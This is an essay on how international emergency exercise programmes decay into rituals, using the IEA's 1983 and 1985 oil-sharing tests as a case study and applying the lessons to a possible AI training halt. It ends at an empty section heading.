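# How International Emergency Exercise Programmes Become Rituals, and How an AI Halt Programme Could Avoid It

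## Standby regimes, their exercises and the signs of decay

A standby regime is an international arrangement whose emergency powers stay unused until a crisis triggers them. Governments tend to negotiate one soon after a disaster. Over the years, the officials who drafted the procedures retire, contact lists go out of date, and nobody knows from experience whether the arrangement would still work. The usual response is to hold exercises, which are planned simulations of an emergency in which the people meant to respond have to carry out the procedures.

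An exercise programme can go stale too, running on schedule for decades while it gradually loses its ability to find problems. The International Energy Agency (IEA), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) have all run programmes long enough that it is fair to ask whether this has happened to them. Their experience is also relevant to a more recent idea, the AI training halt, a coordinated stop, under an agreement between states, to the training of the most capable AI models.

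### Three regimes

The IEA dates from 1974, the year after the first oil crisis began. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, each member must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net oil imports. The treaty behind this duty also requires members to share oil in an emergency. Its 2022 text, published as *Agreement on an International Energy Program* on Likumi.lv, Latvia's database of laws, sets two main thresholds. If the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7 per cent of their normal consumption, each must cut its consumption by 7 per cent. At a loss of 12 per cent, the cut rises to 10 per cent. In both cases the members then divide the remaining oil. A country's "supply right" is its permitted consumption minus the amount it must draw from its reserves. For example, a hypothetical country that may consume 93 units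 a day and must draw 8 from its reserves has a supply right of 85. If its own wells and imports bring in only 70, the other members owe it 15. If they bring in 100, it owes the others 15.

The IEA's emergency measures take effect by default once its secretariat reports a shortage that meets a threshold. A management committee then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report, after which the Governing Board, made up of member governments, has 48 hours to meet. Unless a special majority of the board decides otherwise within a further 48 hours, members must carry out the measures within 15 days. The IEA also has a less formal instrument, the collective action, in which members agree to release stocks after consulting for a couple of days. The IEA counts six of these: in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in March 2026, when the release was the largest yet.

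The IAEA's regime rests on two conventions from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, one on early notification and one on assistance. The Convention on Early Notification sets up a warning system for nuclear accidents that could send radioactive material across a border and endanger another state. States adopted it on 26 September 1986, and it entered into force a month later. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The IAEA's *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020) describes how assistance works, as the agency rehearses it. The affected state sends its request to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which passes it to the authorities that other governments have designated. Those authorities decide whether to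 offer help and what kind, and everyone involved signs a plan that divides up the work.

The WHO's revised International Health Regulations, adopted in 2005 and in force since 2007, oblige states to build and maintain minimum "core capacities" for detecting, assessing, reporting and responding to health events that may concern other countries. The WHO's *After Action Reviews and Simulation Exercises* (2018) lists 13 of them, from laboratories and surveillance to risk communication. States must report on their capacities every year, but exercises, external evaluations and reviews of how a country handled a real outbreak are voluntary.

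These regimes keep different things in reserve. IEA members hold oil and have a duty to share it on a fixed timetable, so an exercise can be measured against that timetable. The nuclear conventions depend on messages arriving and on governments being willing to send teams. Under the health regulations, most of what matters is inside national ministries and hospitals, where an international organiser sees only what the host country allows.

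### Kinds of exercise

The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) defines an exercise broadly, as a way for an organisation to train its people, let them practise, or assess and improve their performance. The definition includes both training and assessment, and a good deal of later confusion comes from treating one as the other.

Most exercises share the same parts. Planners write a scenario, a plausible but fictional chain of events, and break it into "injects". *Simulation exercises in public health settings* (Moulsdale, Turner and colleagues, 2021), a manual for the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, describes injects as pieces of information about the next stage of the story that should stimulate activity, such as a laboratory result or a call from a journalist. A master events list sets out when each inject arrives, who receives it and what the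 planners expect the recipient to do. Control staff send the injects and play the parts of absent agencies, while evaluators watch without taking part.

Types of exercise differ in how much of the real system they use, and therefore in which faults they can reveal.

| Kind | What participants do | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact test | Answer an alert within a set time | Dead telephone numbers, unstaffed duty desks | Whether anyone could act on the alert |
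| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario without activating real systems | Gaps in plans, disputes over who decides | Whether staff, data and equipment would perform as the talkers assume |
| Stress test, or wargame | Play in turns against a group that represents the hazard or an adversary | Plans that hold only while nothing pushes back | Real systems, as with a tabletop |
| Functional exercise | Work from their emergency centres on a fictional event | Slow or garbled coordination between centres | Field teams, stocks and machinery |
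| Full-scale exercise | Activate centres, communications and teams as in a real emergency | Bad shift handovers, overloaded lines, teams that cannot deploy | Conduct when the political and commercial costs are real |

The IAEA runs a graded series of exercises of this sort under the name ConvEx. ConvEx-1 checks whether a country's contact point answers an alert at any hour. ConvEx-2 rehearses the exchange of information and the arranging of assistance. ConvEx-3, the largest, keeps many states and organisations working around the clock for several days. A country that answers a ConvEx-1 alert promptly has shown that someone picked up the message, but very little about how it would perform in ConvEx-3.

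Tabletops deserve particular caution because they are so common. The Cabinet Office notes that they are the predominant format for many British agencies, since they cost little and take little time to arrange. The same guidance warns of a "common error" in discussion exercises, that teams become too ready to accept their own optimistic rationalisations. A minister at a table can order a shipment and assume it arrives, without anyone having to find a driver. A tabletop can still expose a dispute over who has the authority to order the shipment, but a smooth one does not show that anyone could deliver it.

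Even in a full-scale exercise, the control staff can step in to correct or stop play they consider unwanted or unrealistic. There are sound reasons for this power, including safety, but staff can also use it to steer players away from a collapse that a real emergency would have let happen. Players also usually know the date beforehand. An unannounced exercise removes that advantage, and it is the only way to find out who is at the desk on an ordinary night. Exercises of any scale, from a contact test to a full-scale exercise, can be announced or unannounced.

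### Ritualization, decay and useful repetition

Ritualization happens when organisers keep holding an exercise that can no longer show that the system would fail. Decay is the broader term for a programme's loss, over time, of its ability to find and correct faults. A programme can decay because its exercises have become rituals, because the organisers quietly stop holding them, or because the exercises keep finding serious faults that nobody repairs.

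Repetition alone does not show that an exercise has become a ritual. Even when the time and route of a fire drill are known in advance, it still teaches new employees where the stairs are. The IEA describes a similar purpose for the emergency response exercises it has organised since 2002, which is to train delegates and familiarise them with the response system. Each exercise usually has two parts. One, conducted entirely by email, tests communications and data collection in the capitals. The main part, held in Paris, trains delegates in how the oil market works and how a coordinated response proceeds. Because delegates change posts, somebody always needs this training, and a scripted scenario that nobody can fail is suitable for providing it.

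A training drill becomes a problem when an organiser or minister cites it as proof that the system would work. One way to tell a test from a drill is to ask beforehand what result would count as failure and who would record it. If nobody can answer, the event is training at best, and should be judged by whether newcomers can afterwards do something they could not do before. The programme also has to be judged as a whole, because one made up of good drills and no tests may have no way of discovering that the system is broken. An event's label does not reliably show which kind it is, since an organiser can rename a test as training in the year it becomes embarrassing.

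The Cabinet Office warns that "An exercise that demonstrates a perfect plan suggests you wasted the opportunity". This is good advice for planners but a less reliable way to diagnose decay, because a well-practised team may handle even a demanding scenario without faults. A long run of faultless exercises is more suspicious than a single one, especially if the same functions then fail in a real emergency.

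### Four signs and how to measure them

Four signs of decay can be used to compare programmes as different as oil sharing and outbreak response: token participation, safe scenarios, private results and recommendations that nobody carries out. Each sign needs a measure that an outsider could in principle check.

Organisers like to publish the number of countries that took part in an exercise. The IAEA reported 35 for an assistance exercise in March 2020, of which 17 played states asking for help and 18 played states offering it. That figure is more impressive than it looks, because many responders, including IAEA staff, were working from home in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. But a count of countries doesn't show whether a government staffed its emergency centre for three days or had a single official answering emails. Token participation means being counted without activating the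 people or systems a real emergency would need. Participation should therefore be measured by the share of participants that activated those systems and by who filled the decision-making roles. Deputies sent in place of decision-makers are a warning sign. For its most demanding national exercises, the Cabinet Office by default expects key departments to take part at senior official or ministerial level.

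Planners can legitimately narrow a scenario. The Cabinet Office tells them to settle the purpose first and fit the scenario to it, and adds that stating what is not included is often as helpful as defining what is. Later readers can question an exclusion that was written down. The risk depends on who writes the scenario. In the British model, a single exercise director approves the objectives and signs off the final report, so an organisation can design and evaluate its own exercise, although the guidance allows an outside body to do the evaluation. Scenarios can be judged by whether their author is independent of the players, whether exclusions are recorded, and whether they ever go beyond what the existing plans can handle.

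Publication can be measured by how widely exercise results are shared, whether with the organisers alone, the participants, all member governments or the public. The IAEA posts its results and evaluation on a secure website that member states and international organisations can read. If a country wants an exercise to count towards monitoring under the regulations, the WHO requires a short summary within four weeks and publishes it. The full report is optional, and the WHO acknowledges that some states have been reluctant to share results openly.

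There are serious reasons not to publish everything an exercise finds. The WHO urges political leaders not to use exercises for accountability, because people who expect blame conceal what went wrong and nobody learns from the exercise. A published list of faults in a nuclear emergency plan might also help someone with bad intentions. Both are reasons to withhold names and some details, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold everything, because outsiders then cannot tell whether officials have repaired a fault or forgotten it.

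Follow-up is the easiest sign to define and usually the hardest to observe. An after-action report describes what an exercise showed and what should change. (The WHO reserves "after action review" for real events.) Moulsdale and colleagues define the improvement plan that should follow as specific corrective measures, with a responsible party for each and a target date. The WHO template for an action plan likewise has columns for the responsible person or unit and the timeline, but none for whether anyone did the work.

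That missing entry is what the closure rate supplies. It is the share of an exercise's recommendations shown to have been carried out by a set date:

closure rate = recommendations with evidence of completion ÷ all recommendations made

Suppose an exercise produces 20 recommendations. A year later, officials can document 12 as complete, claim without evidence that another five are complete, and have not started on three. The closure rate is 60 per cent, not the 85 per cent officials would claim. If outsiders cannot see the records, the rate is unknown and should not be treated as zero when comparing a secretive programme with an open one. Officials can also inflate the rate by recommending only easy changes. The WHO sorts recommendations into urgent fixes, "quick wins" and longer-term changes that need money or political commitment. A programme that closes all its quick wins and none of the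 rest has a respectable rate but the same weaknesses as before. The best evidence of closure is a later exercise that retests the repaired function.

### The AI training halt

No agreement for an AI training halt is in force. The closest arrangements are recent and much narrower. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. As late as mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert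 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no limit on training. The industry is not asking for a halt either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for laws to slow the most advanced development and for coordination with China, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

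Any exercise programme for a halt would therefore begin with an untested mechanism. The oil treaty at least gives its members something definite to rehearse: a 7 per cent threshold, a secretariat that makes the finding, a timetable in hours and a rule for stopping the process. A halt agreement would need an equivalent for each, and a way to establish that training had stopped in another country's data centres. IEA members have released stocks six times, in five real emergencies, and can compare those releases with what they practised. Parties to a halt would start with no such record, and until the agreement was used, exercises would be almost the only evidence that it could work.

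## The IEA oil-sharing tests, 1976–1992

The IEA rehearsed its oil-sharing rules seven times between 1976 and 1992, in simulations called Allocation Systems Tests (ASTs). The fourth and fifth are unusually well documented. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, sent staff to the planning meetings, watched both tests and published its findings in *Assessment Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983) and *International Energy Agency* (1987). For the later audit, it also read draft memoranda in which American officials argued over what the test should contain. GAO was examining the United States, so the record covers American motives much better than anyone else's. Still, the record lets us follow, decision by decision, how one embarrassing test led to a safer one.

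### How the sharing system worked

Once a shortage had passed the 7 per cent trigger, a country with less than its supply right had an "allocation right" to the difference, and a country with more had an "allocation obligation" to give up the surplus. The IEA expected oil companies to move most of this oil by rerouting their own cargoes, as they would in any shortage. If imbalances remained, companies could make "voluntary offers" to supply or receive oil, and a team of industry experts in Paris, the Industry Supply Advisory Group, matched the offers. If a country had still not met its obligation, the IEA could direct its government to issue mandatory supply orders, which compelled companies to ship oil to the countries that were short.

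About 45 large companies, 17 of them American, regularly took part in this work and reported their supplies to the IEA. Other firms that produced, imported or stored oil were called "non-reporting companies". In the United States, non-reporting companies accounted for about half of domestic oil production and 45 per cent of imports, so the system could hardly work there without them.

From the start, the large companies had said they would volunteer oil only if their domestic competitors carried a proportionate part of the burden, an arrangement called "fair sharing". The United States lost its means of ensuring this in 1981, when it abolished controls on oil prices and allocation. By the mid-1980s, according to GAO's *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985), the United States was the only member that neither had a fair-sharing programme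 nor was setting one up.

### The first three tests

GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program* records that the first test ran in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976, and lists 31 oil companies that took part. The test covered data procedures and the division of work between the secretariat and the industry group, but left out the national emergency organisations that would have to act for each country. The IEA's official history of its first twenty years calls the 1978 test the first full-scale one. The 1980 test added an assessment of the national organisations and included two full monthly rounds of sharing.

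These early tests found faults. GAO (1993), looking back on its earlier work, said that the first test showed fair sharing could be a serious problem and that the second ignored the price companies would receive for their oil. After the third, GAO reported errors in the supply data and the lack of a comprehensive way to settle price disputes. GAO's *Determination of Oil Price in the International Emergency Sharing System* still described price as unresolved in November 1982. Fair sharing, price and bad data were therefore known weaknesses before AST-4 began, and all three remained after AST-5.

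### AST-4 and the 98-dollar barrel

Preparations for AST-4 took 17 months. All 21 members took part in the test, which lasted eight weeks in May and June 1983. Governments and companies simulated the whole sharing process in the first five weeks, then ran a shortened second round without company offers in the last three. The scenario was set in 1981. It combined a partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, with sabotage of Nigeria's oil-loading facilities. In the scenario, members lost 16 per cent of their supply, about 4.9 million barrels a day. This was more than twice the trigger and a much larger disruption than importing countries had ever experienced.

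The United States had the largest allocation obligation. It had lost 1.1 million barrels a day of imports and owed another 1.3 million to other members, so it had to do without 2.4 million of the roughly 16 million barrels it normally consumed each day. The US Department of Energy decided to let the market reduce consumption. It ruled out price controls and compulsory conservation, and it kept adding oil to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock, instead of selling from it. According to a computer model, Americans would use 2.4 million barrels a day less if the price rose from 38 to 98 dollars a barrel. The department assumed that the price would reach that level within two months.

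GAO doubted this, partly because markets had adjusted neither quickly nor smoothly to the smaller shocks of 1973 and 1979. The department also assumed that companies and consumers would not hoard oil, although the scenario specified great uncertainty about future supplies. Hoarding could absorb the whole 1.3 million barrels a day that the United States was supposed to pass on.

The 98-dollar figure also conflicted with the other members' obligations. The department found that world demand would exceed supply even at that price, so it assumed that the other members would close 1.7 million barrels a day of the gap through regulation or by drawing on stocks. But the sharing formula required them to save 2.7 million. If they had saved the full amount in these ways, the price would not have reached 98 dollars, and American consumption would not have fallen enough for the United States to meet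 its target.

An exercise should be able to expose an assumption like this, but AST-4 left it largely untested. The department gave American participants its price forecast before the companies decided what to offer, and told them they could treat it as part of the scenario. The players could therefore react to a price of 98 dollars but could not show that the market would not settle there.

Even so, the forecast alarmed people. The department's figures included petrol at $2.83 a gallon, a national product 5 to 6 per cent lower and about two million more people out of work. Almost all the officials from the ten participating states agreed that the federal government would need an economic relief package. When the department did not produce one, the officials and the National Governors' Association simulated passing a relief bill through Congress and sent it to the President.

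#### The missing international price

The 98-dollar price existed only in the American part of the test, and companies in the international part exchanged oil without prices. After AST-3 the members had agreed to consider including prices, to find out how much haggling would delay deliveries and how many offers would fall through. The question dominated the 17 months of planning. The United States, West Germany and several major companies eventually opposed the idea. The American delegation argued that prices produced in an artificial setting could become false standards in a real emergency, and that simulated negotiations would seriously impede the test. Governments and companies on the other side asked why a company's simulated behaviour should be less believable on price than on anything else. They never reached agreement, so AST-4 went ahead without price negotiations, which many of them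 regarded as the most likely point of failure.

#### Generous offers and a convenient cancellation

American companies offered 8.1 million tonnes of oil against an obligation of 3.1 million. The Energy Department concluded that voluntary, market-based measures had worked and that it had not needed fair sharing. GAO found that ten of the 14 large companies that volunteered oil had either told the department beforehand that they would need a fair-sharing system or had assumed during the test that one existed. Those ten accounted for 95 per cent of the large companies' matched net offers.

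Non-reporting companies, which were taking part for the first time, supplied nearly two-thirds of the total. One firm made more than two-thirds of their offers. It offered more oil than it had imported in all of 1981, and more than the entire American obligation. It had not reduced its stocks and supplies to reflect the disruption, because the department had not told the newcomers to do so.

Two weeks into the test, the department also announced that most suppliers under contract to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve had stopped delivering, citing events beyond their control. On paper, this cut American imports, and with them the American obligation, by 54 per cent. More than two-thirds of the cancelled oil came from the United Kingdom, whose production the scenario had not disrupted. Nobody had consulted the British government, which refused to change its own figures to match. The department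 called the cancellations realistic, citing the 1979 Iranian shortage, though a senior official acknowledged that they were also a quick way to stop filling the reserve. Some IEA officials and observers thought the purpose was to reduce what the United States owed.

Preparation also failed in simpler ways. The department invited the non-reporting companies less than two weeks before the test began. The official who ran the day-to-day American operation admitted he had not read the test guide until the test was under way.

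### What the criticism achieved

The IEA's reviewers called AST-4 a useful training exercise but criticised much of what the United States had done in it: its reliance on price alone, the lack of fair sharing and the doubtful offers from non-reporting companies. Several groups concluded that letting prices rise without restraint was inconsistent with a member's commitments. Delegates repeated the complaints to American officials in private.

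Some of the criticism led to improvements. The secretariat proposed a review of national emergency programmes, during which the United States clarified its policy. It announced in February 1984 that in a severe disruption it would generally sell large amounts from its reserve early and would not rely on high prices alone. GAO found that this made other members more confident in the United States. IEA members had also agreed in December 1983 on a flexible standard for pricing shared oil. *Appraisal report of the International Energy Agency Fourth Allocation Systems Test (AST-4)*, the American department's own assessment, was favourable on the grounds that the test had exposed problems that would probably have been less evident without it.

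AST-4 was badly prepared and left out price, but it was a real test in that it could produce an unwelcome result and did. Within a year of its end, the United States, the largest member, changed its emergency policy. The same criticism also gave American officials a reason to make sure the next test could not embarrass them again.

### Designing AST-5

In May 1984 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended a more demanding test. The committee wanted the Energy Department to settle policy disputes beforehand, involve the states and other outside groups, examine the domestic effects of a shortage, rehearse public information, and either test a fair-sharing scheme or be ready to issue mandatory orders. The department did not carry out most of these recommendations.

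The IEA secretariat was moving in the committee's direction too. During 1984 it proposed that members practise mandatory supply orders, use a common set of oil prices, hold mock price negotiations and rehearse the decisions that come before the trigger. It also preferred two full rounds of sharing. American planners at first liked several of these ideas. Energy Department analysts thought that mandatory orders would give staff needed training, and the United States had itself suggested a pre-trigger phase. Its position then hardened:

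1. In August 1984 it told the secretariat that it opposed the pre-trigger phase. State Department planners had feared, among other things, that using the reserve early might lead to another perceived American failure.
2. In September it told the secretariat that it doubted whether AST-5 could test the effectiveness of emergency policies. The Energy Department also drafted a letter urging non-reporting companies to take part, but never sent it.
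3. In October the members' emergency committee rejected common prices and mock negotiations, and decided not to require mandatory orders.
4. In December the United States proposed that every country should simply assume it had cut consumption to its supply right, without explaining how, and that nobody should use stocks. Companies would put all surplus oil into a common pool.
5. In January 1985 all the other governments and most companies opposed those rules as mechanical and contrary to the treaty. Two governments said that they could not run their planned domestic tests under them.
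6. In February the parties compromised, and in May the committee approved the rules.

The compromise gave the United States most of what it wanted, mainly by making things optional that it had hoped to remove.

| Element | American request | Final rule for AST-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Training in international procedures only | Largely as requested |
| Oil prices | No common price, no mock negotiations | As requested; countries could simulate prices at home |
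| Mandatory supply orders | No requirement | Optional |
| Fair sharing | No duty to explain a national scheme | Optional |
| Cuts in consumption | Assume the cut, explain nothing | Each country chose its cut and could keep its methods to itself |
| Oil stocks | No use of stocks | Countries could use them, but the test would not judge the members' 1984 agreement on releasing stocks |
| Non-reporting companies | Governments could simulate their offers | As requested |
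| Length | One full round and one shortened round | As requested |

The members reduced the test in some respects but made it harder in others. They left known errors in the supply data, which they had cleaned up before earlier tests, and arranged to cancel some agreed deliveries so that the industry group would have to find replacements. The United States supported both changes. It had also pressed for more up-to-date data, but the risk of companies learning their competitors' plans was an obstacle. The added difficulty fell on the people handling data and cargoes, and did not expose any government's policy to judgement.

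A briefing memorandum for the Deputy Secretary of Energy listed, among the American objectives for AST-5, to "minimize AST-4 controversy that could threaten policies" on the reserve, the free market and the 1984 stocks agreement. Several Energy Department officials told GAO that avoiding controversy had not been an objective. But a State Department official acknowledged that criticism of AST-4 had affected the American approach, and said the United States wanted to perform well and be seen as a credible partner. American officials also hoped to persuade other members to rely more on stocks and less on sharing, and another dispute over a test could have made that harder.

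The department's lawyers raised a more specific concern, that under existing regulations a company could escape a mandatory order by refusing to agree on a price or on a way to settle a price dispute. This was a serious flaw in the government's last resort. The lawyers also warned that a detailed look at the orders could lead to an unwanted discussion of fair sharing, and they recommended against a test requirement that might have made the flaw public.

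### Leaving out the states and the smaller companies

Ten states and 27 non-reporting companies took an active part in AST-4. The department credited their participation with substantial benefits, including a better sense of how the private sector would behave. For AST-5, it limited the states and companies outside the regular group to observing.

California asked in March 1985 to take an active part, saying that earlier tests had improved its own plans. An internal analysis had already warned that states would draw attention to domestic policy, and that the resulting conflicts with the federal government could overshadow the international test. In public, the department argued that AST-5 had international aims and that department staff were too busy to deal with the states. An official from Kansas commented afterwards, "you kept your word; our input was zero."

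The department said it had not invited the non-reporting companies because it could not tell how many there were, and inviting only some would be unfair to the rest. GAO checked import and refining records and found that 28 of these companies, together with the 17 regular participants, accounted for 98 per cent of American crude oil imports and 90 per cent of the crude that refineries received. Inviting those 28 would therefore have covered most of the industry. The department also argued that training would burden the companies, but GAO pointed out that it could have asked the companies whether it would.

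### Can an exercise simulate psychology?

The United States had a principled argument for leaving policy out of the tests. In a real shortage, the outcome depends on what millions of buyers and sellers expect and fear, but a test participant who pays an imaginary $98 for a barrel loses no money. The American government wrote that a test could train people to administer a conservation programme but could hardly measure how much oil the programme would save. It thought the IEA's regular reviews of national programmes would yield more meaningful results.

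GAO agreed that nobody could be certain players would behave the same way in an emergency, because no test had moved real oil or raised real prices, and that a policy based on free markets was especially hard to simulate. But it called the conclusion that policies could not be tested "an oversimplification". It noted that researchers routinely evaluate psychological reactions in artificial settings, from market surveys to war games. Energy Department officials replied that such work needs careful preparation, time and money, which they did not believe other countries would provide.

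GAO's more useful answer was that a policy also includes procedures, which can fail however the market behaves. For example, the United States planned to fall back on mandatory orders if companies offered too little oil, but GAO found that the department had no system ready for issuing them. It had not decided how to choose the companies or collected the industry's views on its methods. Some possible methods could be ready in a few days, but others needed new data and up to two months. The department expected to have two or three months before it needed any orders, but GAO thought that hoarding, or companies' reluctance to send oil abroad, could make them necessary sooner. Trying to issue one simulated order would have raised most of these questions in an afternoon, without requiring a theory of consumer behaviour.

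The psychological argument is therefore a good reason to distrust an exercise that claims to predict a price, but not to leave out a legal instrument. The United States also applied the argument inconsistently. It argued against including price in the international part of AST-4, yet it simulated prices at home in the same test and concluded from the results that its market approach could meet an emergency.

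### The oil that companies had to volunteer

AST-5 ran from 20 September to 16 November 1985, with a scenario that cut members' supplies by about 15 per cent. The final rules let each government decide how much of its own emergency system to exercise. The United States used that freedom to create an oil surplus in the exercise.

The United States assumed that it was selling 2.3 million barrels a day from its reserve, and that consumption had fallen by about a million barrels a day in October but not afterwards. Officials told GAO that there was no rationale for the difference between the months. Averaged over the three months of the scenario, the reserve sales and lower consumption provided about 2.7 million barrels a day to replace 1.0 million in lost imports, leaving companies with a surplus of about 1.7 million.

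The department then forbade companies to put any of this surplus into storage, even for a month. The IEA's own rule was looser, and no American law would have let the government stop companies from building stocks in a real crisis. The American guidelines also limited companies to exchanging the surplus with their own foreign affiliates. They had to report what was left as having "No Present Destination" and then offer it to the IEA. That category was normally reserved for the occasional cargo without a known buyer. GAO judged that the voluntary offers therefore "were not in fact voluntary".

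The secretariat treated the oil without a destination as if it belonged to a 22nd country. The United States had sent away 1.7 million barrels a day when it needed to give up only about 1.2 million, so despite its large surplus it was credited with an allocation right, a right to receive half a million back. According to GAO, the department knew that its instructions would produce this right if companies followed them correctly. Because the United States had no obligation to meet, the department did not need to use fair sharing or mandatory orders.

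Department officials defended the pool of oil as a substitute for ordinary trade. They said that in a real shortage companies would sell their surplus to foreign buyers, which the test rules prevented. GAO agreed that the limits on trade were unrealistic, but not that companies facing a shortage of unknown length would regard full tanks as a surplus.

More than half of the American oil that the IEA matched with recipients came from companies that were not in the test. The department made offers on behalf of these non-reporting companies, and the IEA matched about a million barrels a day of that oil, compared with 747,000 from the companies that took part. GAO found that officials had worked from monthly import totals and made up the ships, ports and dates, although they had told GAO that they used disguised records of real shipments. Some of the ships took six weeks to make a voyage of 10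 to 14 days. The experts in Paris could not work out where these ships were supposed to be and had to estimate new loading dates.

In previous tests the industry group had needed to press companies repeatedly for enough oil. This time it had too much and sent a substantial part of the American oil back, so it got no practice in obtaining oil from reluctant companies. It did practise handling large volumes, redirecting about 2.1 million barrels a day, more than in AST-4 and more than it expected to handle in a real emergency.

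### A successful test

Nearly everyone judged AST-5 a success. The Energy Department reported that the test had met all the IEA's objectives. The industry group found the training adequate, and most of the 17 other governments that submitted written assessments called the exercise useful. Only Italy was generally dissatisfied, because it considered the test unrealistic without prices. One American oil company doubted that the system would run so smoothly once real money was involved.

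The verdict was fair given the test's stated purpose. People had learned to submit data, calculate rights and match cargoes, and GAO agreed that the test went well within its design. But the members' emergency committee went further and said that AST-5 had again demonstrated that the system could handle a large disruption effectively and equitably. The test could not support that conclusion, because it had no prices and abundant oil was supplied on instruction. The United States had wanted the test guide to state that participants' actions were unlikely to indicate what they would do in a real disruption. Other members thought this wording too negative, partly because it might discourage companies from taking part, and toned it down.

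The American government left many of its plans out of the exercise, including mandatory orders, economic relief and public information. It simulated its use of the reserve only in part, giving oil to companies in fixed shares although the real procedure was an auction. It did rehearse the auction separately, in a test sale of about a million barrels shortly after AST-5. Other governments did more under the same rules. Fifteen of them simulated domestic allocation systems, at least five practised fair sharing, three simulated prices and Sweden issued a mock mandatory order. The IEA's optional rules nevertheless let the member whose plans had caused most concern leave those plans out.

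Some known faults remained after the test. Import and export figures from trading partners still disagreed, in some cases by enough to turn a country's right to receive oil into an obligation to supply it. Seven governments complained about the discrepancies. The secretariat recommended that future tests be more comprehensive and suggested simulating company negotiations, an idea the members had rejected a year earlier.

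### The last two tests

The sixth test, in 1988, partly followed that recommendation. According to the IEA, it again centred on training but included "pricing elements", along with new procedures for handling offers and further cancellations of agreed deliveries. The agency gives no details of how the test dealt with price. The seventh, in 1992, concentrated on training new members of the industry group and used actual data from the Gulf crisis of 1990–1991. It led to extensive recommendations, which the Governing Board endorsed as an "Action Programme", and the IEA then completely revised its operating manuals.

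The tests after AST-5 restored some difficulty, and documented changes followed the seventh, so AST-5 did not begin a steady decline. The evidence on these later tests is thinner because it comes from the IEA itself and describes aims and improvements more than failures. The most recent item in GAO's 1993 list of its work on the tests is the audit of AST-5. GAO did record that the American position on fair sharing, a problem first identified in 1976, had not changed since early 1984.

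The IEA's account of its first two decades mentions no decision to end the series. It expected a check of the data systems in 1995 that could provide material for another allocation test. But AST-7 is the last test it lists, and the emergency response exercises that began in 2002 took a different form. The series most likely ended because members had lost interest in the procedure being tested. As of 1993, they had never activated the sharing system. Neither the Iranian shortage of 1979 nor the loss of Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil in 1990 was large enough to trigger it. In January 1991, members responded with the more flexible coordinated measures they had been developing since 1981, chiefly the release of stocks. The United States had been trying to promote this approach when it narrowed AST-5. The tests were also expensive for the oil companies, some of which had asked for longer intervals between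 them.

The replacement had been tested much less thoroughly. The IEA tested the coordinated measures once, in early 1988, in what it described as more of a textbook exercise. Oil companies did not take part, and governments worked through their administrative and legal steps but did not simulate the consultations in which they would have to agree on what to do. The IEA had planned a second test a few years later, but decided the Gulf crisis had provided enough practice and postponed it until 1995.

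## The IEA's emergency response exercises since the oil-sharing tests

Ten years after the last oil-sharing test, the IEA began a new series called emergency response exercises. By then its members expected to meet a shortage by releasing oil stocks, so the exercises teach officials how to agree on a release and carry it out. The IEA's secretariat described the exercises in a questionnaire for the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*, in which international bodies explain their own working methods. The OECD published the answers without endorsing them.

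### What happens in an exercise

The IEA calls the email test of communications and data collection the "exercise in capitals". The main exercise brings delegates to Paris for about two days. They watch a crisis unfold in simulated news clips, which a film company makes with IEA staff as actors. They then discuss what to do, first in small groups led by the more experienced delegates and then all together. The facilitator is an independent oil expert, usually retired from the industry. The delegates are learning the "Initial Contingency Response Plan", the IEA's sequence of steps for a coordinated release.

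The US Department of Energy publishes a notice when American oil companies are due to attend such meetings, often with the agenda. According to its *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2018), the main exercise of June 2018 was to open with two training sessions. These covered the oil market during a disruption, the emergency response system, data collection, dealing with the media and a scenario from an earlier exercise. Delegates would then hear the ground rules and discuss their first supply crisis. On the second day they would work through two more, the last in plenary, and finish with "key takeaways". The schedule therefore left little more than a day for all three crises.

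AST-4, by contrast, ran for eight weeks on a single crisis and took 17 months to prepare. The present exercises take about six months to prepare. The work has changed even more than the length. In the old tests, people noticed wrong figures because they disrupted the matching of cargoes with countries. Delegates now meet in a discussion group, where they can propose a release of any size without disrupting anything.

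Oil companies now mostly advise on the exercises. Their representatives help guide the design through the Industry Advisory Board, a group of company experts, and some join the discussion in Paris. A six-hour session in 2016 admitted companies only as observers. The department's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2016) anticipated that no discussion group would contain enough company representatives to need a federal official to monitor it.

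The modern exercise starts with a contact test by email, followed by a tabletop exercise in Paris. In the email test, national officials do something they would have to do in a real emergency, and they can visibly fail by answering late or sending incomplete data. The Paris part is a training course that includes simulations. The IEA told the OECD that the exercises keep the response system workable despite staff turnover, and that delegates range from newly hired trainees to senior experts.

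The same account also makes the stronger claim that familiarity with the system "ensures that countries have the necessary capacity and knowledge" to carry out a collective action. Training can give officials the knowledge, but capacity also depends on whether a government can get the oil out of storage and to buyers. Participants in the Paris meeting room don't have to show that their governments can do this.

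### Dates and attendance

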